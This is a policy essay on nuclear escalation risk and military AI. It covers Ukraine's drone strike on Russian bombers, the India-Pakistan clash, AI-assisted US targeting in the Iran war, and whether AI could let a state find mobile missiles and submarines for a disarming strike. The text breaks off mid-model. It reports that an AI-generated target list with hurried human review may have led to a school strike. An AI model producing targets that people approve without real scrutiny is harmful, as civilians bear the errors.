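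Acton (2018) extended the argument to modern command systems, such as satellites, radars and communication links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Acton identifies three ways in which an attack on these systems could create pressure to escalate. One is the crisis instability that Schelling described. Another is misinterpreted warning, in which a state mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton gives the example of Russia attacking American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get through to targets in Europe. The attack would look like preparation for nuclear war to officials in Washington.

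Acton calls the remaining mechanism the damage-limitation window. A state may be confident that it can retaliate but still fear that it is losing the means to limit the damage from a nuclear war, such as the sensors that guide its missile defences. If it thinks nuclear war is likely, it has a reason to act before it loses them.

Spiderweb triggered none of these very strongly. It did not hit Russia's warning systems, and the bombers had been bombing Ukraine, which gave Russia a conventional explanation for the attack. Ukraine came closer to Acton's scenarios in May 2024, when its drones damaged a nuclear early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. The SBU later made the conventional explanation for Spiderweb less convincing by saying, in its anniversary statement, that destroying part of the "nuclear triad" gave the operation its particular significance.

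In Posen's and Acton's accounts, each side reacts to the other's last move, which leaves time for warning signs. Rebecca Hersman, an American nuclear policy specialist, argued in a 2020 article that this picture may be out of date. Cold War strategists imagined escalation as a ladder that states climb one rung at a time and can stop climbing. Hersman thinks cyberattacks, disinformation and precision weapons can open shortcuts, which Hersman calls wormholes. A dispute well below open war could suddenly become a strategic crisis, without the intermediate stages at which leaders would expect to notice the danger and talk. Wan quotes Hersman as describing such escalation as "accelerated and decidedly non-linear".

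Spiderweb fits the first half of this argument. An intelligence service used small drones and rented trucks to reach strategic nuclear aircraft thousands of kilometres behind the front. On a traditional escalation ladder, sabotage would be near the bottom and an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces near the top. But Russia did not respond at the strategic level, and its leaders had already experienced smaller attacks of this kind over the previous two and a half years. Drones had damaged bombers at Engels in December 2022 and destroyed a Tu-22M3 at Soltsy, in north-western Russia, in August 2023.

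### What Russia's nuclear doctrine allows

President Vladimir Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine in November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible.

| Condition, in shortened form | Did Spiderweb meet it? |
|---|---|
| Reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies | No |
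| Use of nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against them | No |
| Actions affecting critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Arguably |
| Conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus | Hardly, since Russia lost aircraft but no territory |
| Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border | No, because the drones took off inside Russia |

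The attack arguably met the doctrine's infrastructure condition, because the doctrine names air-based forces as part of Russia's nuclear deterrent and a destroyed bomber cannot take part in a response. But losing seven heavy bombers would barely affect a response that missiles could deliver within minutes, and it is unclear whether a parked aircraft counts as infrastructure. The condition was not a new threat aimed at Ukraine's drones, since the 2020 doctrine contained a similar one.

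The revision made a bigger change to the condition for using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. Under the 2020 version, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, such an attack had to threaten "the very existence of the state". The revised version requires only a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity, which could be much smaller. Kristensen and colleagues caution that nobody outside Russia knows whether its military changed its plans to match the new wording.

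The doctrine permits Putin to use nuclear weapons but does not oblige him to. One of its stated principles is to keep enemies uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use, much like American calculated ambiguity towards Iraq in 1991. The doctrine also lists precision weapons and combat drones among the dangers that nuclear deterrence is supposed to neutralise, but deterrence did not prevent Ukraine's drone attack.

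Under another clause, Russia considers an attack by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear state to be a joint attack by both, which could have made the episode far more dangerous. The United States said that Ukraine had given it no notice. Three days after the attack, Russia urged Washington and London to restrain Kyiv, according to Daily Sabah. Wan thinks the results could have been catastrophic if Moscow had seen the attack as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces through Ukraine. Nobody can test that claim, but it shows that Russian leaders would most have needed to know whether the West had used Ukraine in this way. On 4 June, Putin discussed the attack with President Donald Trump in a phone call of about 75 minutes and said that Russia would respond.

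### Why Russia held back

Starchak confidently concludes from Russia's restraint that attacks like this in a local conventional war will not provoke a nuclear response. One reason to believe this is that Russian leaders may have a high and fairly stable threshold for nuclear use, whatever their doctrine allows. They also did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, which was a more obvious affront to Russian sovereignty. Trinkunas and Lin offer a related explanation, the stability-instability paradox. When both sides fear nuclear war, each may feel freer to hurt the other by non-nuclear means.

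The small size of the loss explains the restraint equally well. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), the table that accompanies the count by Kristensen and colleagues, shows 60 heavy bombers among 595 strategic launchers. Adding back the seven destroyed Tu-95s makes 602, so the attack removed a little over 1 percent of Russia's launchers. It did not damage any of the roughly 1,600 warheads Russia has deployed on land-based and submarine missiles. If this is the main explanation, Russia might show less restraint after a more damaging attack. Starchak points out that the positions of Russian submarines in port are also known. A Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles, so sinking one at its pier would destroy more than twice as many launchers as Spiderweb did.

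Ukraine's lack of nuclear weapons may have mattered as much. It could not follow the drones with a nuclear strike, so Russia lost nothing by waiting. If American drones had burned the same seven bombers, Russian generals would have had to consider whether American missiles were about to follow.

Kursk and the earlier drone attacks cannot show which explanation is right, because Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, carried out all of them and none did much harm to Russia's nuclear forces. Russia's restraint in June 2025 is also weak evidence about how likely it is to answer an attack like Spiderweb with nuclear weapons. A single attack would bring no nuclear response 95 percent of the time if the risk were 5 percent, and 99 percent of the time if it were 1 percent. One outcome therefore hardly helps to distinguish the two risks, although one is five times the other. Twenty such attacks without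 a nuclear response would be stronger evidence, since that would happen 82 percent of the time with the lower risk and 36 percent with the higher one.

Starchak's argument rests on both the lack of escalation after this one attack and the bombers' weekly use in conventional strikes. Because Russia uses them as conventional weapons, it must expect its enemy to treat them that way. This reasoning seems right for bombers in this war, but it is much less reassuring about submarines or a war with NATO.

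Russian threats had deterred Washington more than Kyiv. Trinkunas and Lin write that fear of nuclear use led the Biden administration to limit the weapons it gave Ukraine and to signal those limits to Moscow. Ukraine responded by developing more long-range weapons of its own. Russia's success in deterring the United States may therefore have encouraged Ukraine to find ways of attacking that its allies could not veto.

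Russia has reacted more slowly, by moving and replacing forces. Satellite images show most Tu-95s at Ukrainka and the Tu-160s scattered across several bases. In November 2026 a spokesman for Ukraine's air force said that Russia was moving its bombers again and that they could return to European Russia within half a day to prepare another strike, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Strikes Put Russia's Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*. Starchak worries more that Russia will make up for the lost bombers with more missiles or submarines. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Russia says it will keep to the limits for now, but inspectors can no longer check whether it does.

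### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Three weeks before Spiderweb, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, had fired missiles at each other. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck what it described as militant sites on Pakistani territory. By 10 May each side was attacking the other's air bases with conventional missiles and drones. Indian missiles hit Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. A ceasefire began that day.

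Here both sides had nuclear weapons and neither used them, so restraint does not depend on the attacker lacking them. But the fighting lasted four days, outside governments pressed hard for a ceasefire, and neither side appears to have tried to destroy the other's nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how Pakistan would have interpreted a second week of strikes around Rawalpindi. Both governments were also receiving poor information. Wan reports a wave of AI-generated content during the fighting, and cites researchers who think such campaigns are meant to push governments towards harsher positions. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) add in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that rival great powers now back India and Pakistan for the first time, which gives a future crisis another way to spread.

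India and Pakistan both concluded that they needed more conventional missiles. In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command to operate them. In January 2026 India's army chief said that India needed a rocket and missile force too, citing Pakistan's and China's. A separate command could reduce entanglement if it keeps conventional missiles, bases and crews apart from nuclear ones, so that an enemy can attack one without threatening the other. It would also give each side many more missiles to fire early in a crisis, and the defender would have only minutes to decide whether an incoming missile was nuclear. Under a 2005 agreement, the two countries notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles or wartime launches.

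## AI-assisted targeting and the strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. Both countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a much larger war that was still unresolved in early December. Iran is not known to have had a nuclear weapon in either war, but it had uranium enriched close to weapons grade. In the second war, the US military used AI to help choose its targets.

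### What the strikes hit

In its brief part of the 2025 campaign, the United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, the main sites of Iran's enrichment programme. According to the official account, republished by the monitoring group Airwars, seven B-2 bombers flew for 18 hours, and the first dropped two 30,000-pound bunker-busting bombs. President Donald Trump said the enrichment programme was "obliterated". The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven facilities, all holding declared nuclear material, that the Israeli and American attacks affected.

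Nuclear sites were a small part of the 2026 campaign. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) reports more than 13,000 targets, including over 2,000 for command and control and 1,450 in the arms industry. Using satellite images, the IAEA identified damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor.

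US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gave a running total of about 6,000 targets after 13 days. The total rose to more than 11,000 in a 28 March update and more than 13,000 by 6 April. The daily averages below are calculated from these rounded figures and exclude Israel's strikes.

| Period | US targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
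| Days 1 to 13 | About 6,000 | 460 |
| Days 14 to 29 | About 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | About 2,000 | 220 |

A count of targets is a poor guide to what the bombing achieved. The White House announced in April that Iran could no longer make ballistic missiles or long-range drones. But the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, quoted by Fox News, said Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones. When the ceasefire that began on 8 April collapsed three months later, Iran was able to resume firing.

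### From sensor data to a strike order

The targeting AI is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It is a decision-support system, meaning it proposes actions and people are supposed to decide on them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works.

Maven first puts drone video, satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, such as a missile launcher. An analyst checks the identification. If the target is worth attacking, the software lists the aircraft and missiles within reach and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer picks one and orders the attack, and the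 same sensors show whether it worked.

Since late 2024, Maven has also included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for lists of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get new lists minutes after damage reports arrive. Anthropic later refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is now replacing Claude with other companies' models.

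Officials have confirmed that AI was used in the war but have not said how large its role was. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. According to The Decoder's summary of a Washington Post report, which cited three people familiar with the system, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. The Guardian reported that Maven also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess whether a strike is legal. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed.

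Estimates of the time and staff saved vary widely. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An anonymous official credited image recognition with a tenfold increase in speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. An opinion article in Rudaw, a Kurdish outlet, quotes an executive at Palantir, which sells the software, as saying that one person could now do in two weeks what had taken 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003. That would be at least a 650-fold gain in output per person.

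CSIS probably gives Maven too much credit when it describes the thousand targets of the first day as ten times what was possible before the software. The Palantir executive's comparison, also about a thousand targets, implies that a military without AI can have that many ready if it starts six months early. The United States probably had that time, since it chose the date of this war and had watched Iran for decades.

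The later weeks of the war are better evidence. According to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the targets emerged in real time. That is over 100 a day that nobody could have listed before the war. Caine credited rapid command-and-control systems. He didn't name Maven, but it fits that description.

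### Where speed runs out

The number of targets a military can hit in a day is limited by its slowest step:

targets hit = the smallest of F, A and W

where F is how many targets it can find in a day, A is how many its officers can approve, and W is how many its aircraft and missiles can reach. AI mainly raises F. Rudaw's article gives Maven's rate as 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100 before AI. The United States never struck anything like 5,000 a day, and its pace fell by half between the first two weeks and the last. If the claim about Maven is even roughly right, the limit by then was weapons, aircraft or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

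Too many proposed targets put pressure on the people who approve them. If twenty officers working 12-hour shifts split 100 proposals a day, they can spend nearly two and a half hours on each one, but with 5,000 they have less than three minutes. Commanders can hire more reviewers or discard most of the proposals, but they can also let the review become a formality. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation.

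On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps had never recorded the change. Klare cites a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also reports that officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both accounts could be right, since someone failed to update the map and a hurried review would have been less likely to catch the mistake.

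### Missile stocks

The war used up American missiles much faster than factories could replace them. The Pentagon has not published its figures, so the estimates below come mostly from CSIS. CNN's sources said these estimates closely match classified data, according to a CNN report cited by The Jerusalem Post.

| Weapon | Estimated use in the 2026 war | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | Over 1,000, about 30% of the stock | 86 bought in an average year |
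| THAAD interceptor, for ballistic missiles | Up to 290, at least half the stock | About 96 a year |
| Patriot interceptor | Almost half the stock | Over 600 delivered in 2025 |

Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore* reports that Tomahawk stocks may not return to their earlier level until 2030 or 2031. The administration has asked for roughly $70 billion for munitions in fiscal year 2027, nearly three times the current level.

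Nimra Javed, a Pakistani researcher, links this demand to AI in *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Javed argues that a military that can find more targets will want more missiles to hit them, and that its rivals will want more to survive the losses. Javed reports that the US Navy asked for a 1,200 percent increase in Tomahawk production after the war, but concedes there is no evidence that decision-support software caused the higher demand.

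Faster targeting uses more missiles if a time limit ends the campaign. If allies or voters will tolerate only 38 days of war, a military that finds targets twice as fast will hit twice as many, and Javed's argument holds. But if the military means to hit 13,000 particular targets, it will use about as many missiles in 38 days as in 76. The war in Iran had elements of both cases, since the Pentagon had a list of industries to destroy and the president was under pressure to stop.

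Interceptors offer a better test, because the number fired depends on how many missiles the enemy launches. Army Times (2026) reports that the United States fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors in the June 2025 war, or about 8 to 12 a day. Cronkite News (2026) gives estimates of 198 in the first 16 days of the 2026 war, which is also about 12 a day. The second war depleted the stock mainly because it was longer. AI may even have saved interceptors by helping to find launchers quickly, which was presumably one reason Iran's daily missile attacks fell by 90 percent after the fifth day, a decline reported by FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy institute.

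Small peacetime orders explain much of the rest. A thousand Tomahawks is almost twelve years of purchases at 86 a year, so any long air war would have caused a shortage. The plan to raise THAAD production from 96 a year to 400 dates from 29 January, a month before the war began. AI probably added to the demand for strike missiles by making a fast campaign possible, but it is hard to find figures for this effect.

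Rebuilding the missile stock could still contribute to an arms race. In *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired*, Park worries less about a shortage in Iran than about one in the Western Pacific, where the United States might have to fight China. The new missiles could be used in that war too, so Chinese planners have no reason to treat them as replacements for those fired at Iran. If the orders go well beyond what the war consumed, as a budget nearly three times larger suggests, China may well respond with more missiles or better-protected bases.

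### Iran's missing uranium

Just before the 2025 war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent, and reaching that level from 60 percent takes little further enrichment. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, as enough for one bomb. At 60 percent enrichment, Iran's stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs.

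Inspectors used to visit Iranian nuclear sites almost daily, but they have not seen this uranium since June 2025. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in February that much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan, which seemed to have survived the first war. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance. The IAEA asked to look inside, but Iran refused.

Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to see it the next day, when the bombing started. As of a confidential report of 13 November, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

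Iran still allowed some inspections after the bombing. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, but in September it agreed to new procedures and let inspectors into some undamaged sites. European governments then brought back UN sanctions, and in November Iran declared the September agreement over. Since the second war began, inspectors have reached only the Bushehr power plant. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years.

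Iran says that inspections gave the attackers legal cover. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, reports that in November Iran also complained about an American offer of $20 million for information on its nuclear work, saying it could tempt inspectors to spy. A few hundred kilograms of uranium in a tunnel cannot be seen from above, and the offer suggests that Washington, too, lacks a full picture of the programme, even after striking 13,000 targets with the help of the most advanced targeting software ever used in a war.

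### Hiding, rushing or finding another deterrent

A government that expects to be bombed has several possible responses, and the evidence that Iran has adopted them is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for hiding, which Iran began before the strikes. It kept much of its nuclear programme secret before 2002. In February 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA early notice of new facilities and withdrew the wider access it had granted voluntarily. On 12 June 2025 it was at least prepared to show inspectors its new plant. The strikes made the problem much worse, because declaring a site now looks like telling attackers where to strike.

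There is no public evidence that Iran is rushing to build a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. This is more reassuring about large plants, which satellites can watch, than about a small underground one, which would be enough for Iran to enrich uranium from 60 percent to 90 percent.

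Biological weapons could in theory appeal to a country that keeps losing its nuclear plants, since a weapons laboratory is smaller and looks like any other laboratory. In April 2025, two months before the first strikes, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) found that Iran still intended to do offensive biological research. That finding is only a judgement about intent, and it dates back to 2019, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), so it cannot be a reaction to the bombing. Iran belongs to the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons and denies violating them.

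In July 2025 the United States (2025) told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that Iran was developing drug-based agents as part of an active chemical weapons programme. In November 2026 CNN reported intelligence that Iran was considering using a dirty bomb or chemical weapons against senior American officials in Washington. The officials who described the intelligence disagreed about whether Iran could or would carry out such an attack, and Iran called the report baseless. Even if all these claims are true, they don't show that Iran is substituting one kind of weapon for another, and the general evidence for such substitution is weak. A secret chemical weapons programme would also do little to deter air strikes.

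Iran has visibly turned to conventional deterrence. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, which cut off a large part of the world's oil trade, and attacked ships and Gulf states with mines, missiles and drones. According to CBS News' *Live Updates*, Iran's top security official said on 4 December that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. An Iranian general could reasonably conclude that mines have given the country more leverage than its nuclear program did.

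### The case that bombing works

Supporters think the strikes discourage proliferation. A nuclear programme costs billions and takes decades, and other governments have now watched two countries destroy much of one in 12 days. The attackers also showed that they knew where the targets were. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed on the first day of the 2026 war. A state that expects to lose its plants, and perhaps its leaders, before it gets a bomb has less reason to start a programme.

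Eighteen months after the first strikes, Iran has not tested a weapon or been seen rebuilding, which is what this view predicts. But outside observers would see the same thing if the government were hiding its work or waiting for the war to end.

Earlier strikes on nuclear programmes had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq turned to the secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 war. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have begun another. Syria had relied on North Korean help and soon fell into civil war, whereas Iraq had its own scientists and plenty of oil money. Iran looks more like Iraq in this respect, because it has spent decades learning to make centrifuges and may be able to replace those destroyed by bombs.

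A threat of bombing is also less likely to deter a state that expects to be attacked even if it gives in. Suppose a government values a bomb at 30 units, would lose 40 in an attack, and thinks it has a 40 percent chance of finishing the bomb before an attack stops it. Trying is worth 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 40, or −12. Giving up is worth 0 if it guarantees safety, so the government should give up. But if the government thinks it would still face a 50 percent chance of attack, giving up is worth −20, and trying for the bomb becomes the better choice. With these invented numbers, the threat stops working once that chance exceeds 30 percent.

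Iran and the United States draw opposite lessons from February 2026. Their negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on the 17th and the 26th, with Grossi advising on verification, and the attack on Iran came on the 28th. Iran sees this as proof that talks offer no protection. The United States would reply that Iran had given nothing up, since it still had its uranium and was keeping inspectors out of the tunnels. Strikes would discourage the next attempt only if Iran believed that handing over the uranium would stop the bombing. On 4 December, Trump said that renewed Israeli strikes "would certainly make sense" once Israel had a new government, but he did not say what Iran could do to prevent them.

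## Using AI to find missile launchers and submarines

In the war with Iran, American forces that missed a missile launcher could look for it again the next day. A government trying to disarm a nuclear power would have only one chance, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. No state has ever attempted such a strike, so arguments about whether AI could make one possible rest on engineering estimates, simple models and the history of submarine hunting in the Cold War.

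### Accuracy and remote sensing

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was making nuclear arsenals harder to protect. States protect their weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them, or having so many that some would survive an attack. Lieber and Press thought all three methods were becoming less effective.

Missile silos have lost the most protection against attack. The Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If each warhead hits or misses independently, an attacker needed 49 warheads in 1985, but only two by 2017, to be 99 percent sure of destroying one silo.

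Hiding nuclear weapons still protects them better than hardening their sites, but Lieber and Press expect hiding to become more difficult. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq had great difficulty finding mobile missiles. The United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their data to commanders faster. Nuclear arsenals also shrank after the Cold War, so their size offers less protection.

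Lieber and Press concluded from this that a treaty cutting only nuclear weapons would reduce the number of targets an attacker must destroy, while the sensors and conventional weapons that threaten those targets keep improving. They advised the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further nuclear cuts, because they thought an arms race was nearly inevitable and restraint would gain little. This advice is weaker than the warning behind it, because even an arms race that nobody can prevent can go faster or slower, and they concede in their own brief that American counterforce might push other states into deploying their weapons in dangerous ways.

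Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for applying their claim to American missile submarines. This gap is serious because a state with safe submarines can still retaliate after losing every silo.

### A scenario for the 2030s

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, discusses submarines among many other topics. A shorter version, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, followed in June.

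Pimpale sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038. Either the United States or China has pulled well ahead in AI, and its systems, which need not be superintelligent, do most programming and nearly all routine office work. Russia appears only as a target, because it has no significant AI industry. In this account, AI undermines deterrence indirectly, by making it quick and cheap to build military hardware that engineers have understood for decades but that no government could afford in the necessary numbers.

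The attacker would have to destroy the enemy's silos before the missiles left them, find its mobile launchers and submarines, and shoot down any missiles that survived. Its leaders would also have to be willing to start a nuclear war. Pimpale thinks very accurate missiles with much smaller warheads could reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, assuming the strike works, which might make some leaders more willing.

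Pimpale's economic argument is based on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the side building missiles has no comparable AI, the defender gains the advantage.

To show that such a fall is possible, Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending and administration another 21 to 22 percent, most of it for desk work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent pays for making and launching the rockets. So even if AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the cost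 of making and launching rockets by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that much of this cost is also desk work, some of it hidden in the price of components. For example, a device that satellites use to measure their orientation can sell for over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. The tenfold figure depends on this argument, which may be right.

### What 2026 has already overtaken

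Some of Pimpale's assumptions about AI were out of date within months. Pimpale says AI systems in 2026 can do software tasks that take a person about an hour, and expects them to manage multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. But in July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude had translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. Pimpale also reports a common view that AI lacks creativity in research, but notes that AI systems have started to make discoveries in mathematics and physics.

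The mid-2030s now looks several years too late, at least for programming. But Pimpale expects that, even with excellent AI, building new satellites would take at least a year or two, an effective missile defence three to five years, and new submarines five to seven. If AI eliminated six years of design from a ten-year programme, the programme would still take four years.

The size of the lead matters more than the date. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If that lead held, an American missile defence designed by AI would still be years from completion when China got equally good AI. The scenario needs a much bigger lead, and Pimpale is openly unsure whether one will appear or which country would have it.

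### Launchers on land

Russia and China keep some of their long-range nuclear missiles on trucks. In peacetime the trucks mostly stay in known garrisons, where they are as easy to hit as a silo. Tracking them becomes important when they move onto the roads in a crisis.

Radar satellites can detect trucks at night and through cloud. According to Pimpale, one passes over a given region about every 30 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by the next pass, so an attacker would want continuous coverage. The United States is developing a satellite system to track moving vehicles and plans to launch the first satellites in 2028. Image-recognition software like Maven's would distinguish the launchers from ordinary trucks.

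The defender can cover its roads with wire mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras, and it can build dummy launchers. Pimpale thinks all this would take only weeks or months. The attacker might then develop satellites that detect engine exhaust leaking through the mesh, and the defender might seal the resulting tunnels or switch to electric power. By that stage the defender would have an expensive, fixed network of tunnels, much like one the United States considered and rejected for its MX missile in the 1980s. Pimpale counts this as a partial success for the attacker. But if many of the missiles would survive, which Pimpale thinks plausible, the network would still work despite its expense.

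MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, criticizes earlier studies for assuming that crews would operate their launchers badly. Crews who know when satellites will pass, and choose their routes and shelters accordingly, are much harder to track. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, add that the technologies exposing mobile forces could also help protect them through better deception, communications and warning of attack.

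### Submarines at sea

Submarines are far harder to find. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar and almost every other signal except low-frequency sound, and the ocean is noisy and getting noisier. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine would still face a catastrophe.

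Pimpale agrees that no single sensor will be enough to find submarines. Radar satellites may detect the faint wake of a submarine that is moving fast or near the surface. Lasers can find one within about 200 metres of the surface, but not through cloud or sea ice. Magnetic detectors work only at short range, because each doubling of distance cuts the signal to an eighth. Underwater drones could follow a submarine once something else had located it, if they had enough power and could navigate by themselves.

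AI might be able to combine many weak signals of a launcher's or submarine's location into a reliable one. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead could build the whole system needed for this in two to four years. Winter-Levy doubts that merging the data would be so easy and cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

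The historical evidence is mixed. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was much better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realized. Those submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans had laid listening devices. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt, so a defender can evidently remain vulnerable for years. But the United States benefited from geography that would not help China find American submarines, which sail straight into the open Atlantic and Pacific. A retired American naval intelligence officer also said in 2018 that the US Navy could not be sure of finding China's submarines when a crisis began, even though they are noisier than American ones.

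### The price of stopping the survivors

Because some weapons would probably survive, Pimpale considers missile defence essential to the plan. The current American system is far from good enough. It has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance of a hit to about 96 percent, but the United States would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads.

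Pimpale mainly proposes putting a large number of interceptors in orbit to hit missiles just after launch, before they release their warheads and decoys. The Reagan administration explored this idea in its missile defence programme in the 1980s, and the Trump administration has revived it as Golden Dome. Because the interceptors circle the earth, nearly all of them are too far from any given launch to stop the missile. Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors, and that stopping ten fired together from one submarine takes 100,000.

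The estimated cost is only about $20 billion, but it depends heavily on future prices. The last column below shows the cost using Pimpale's figure for current launch costs and the inflation-adjusted price of the 1980s interceptors.

| Cost of 100,000 interceptors weighing 1,000 kg each | Pimpale's estimate | Without the expected savings |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | $10 billion, at $100 per kg | $160 billion, at $1,600 per kg |
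| Manufacture | $10 billion, at $100,000 each | $88–147 billion, at $0.88–1.47 million each |
| Total | $20 billion | About $250–310 billion |

A country that spends over $800 billion a year on defence could afford even the higher total, but that total covers buying the interceptors only once, and satellites in low orbits last only a few years. Winter-Levy cites a very different figure, $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

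Even 100,000 interceptors in orbit would leave little margin for error, because each of the ten missiles would face roughly one interceptor. If each interceptor succeeded 90 percent of the time, the chance of stopping all ten would be only 35 percent. A submarine may carry up to 20 missiles. Pimpale therefore adds a second layer of ground-based interceptors and expects AI to cut the price of each from about $70 million to $3 million.

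### A hundred launchers

A simple model shows how good all these systems would have to be. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, each with one missile carrying one warhead. The attacker finds each launcher with probability *d* and destroys it, once found, with probability *k*. A launcher then survives with probability 1 − *dk*. If a defence stops a share *m* of the surviving missiles, and every launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance that nothing gets through is

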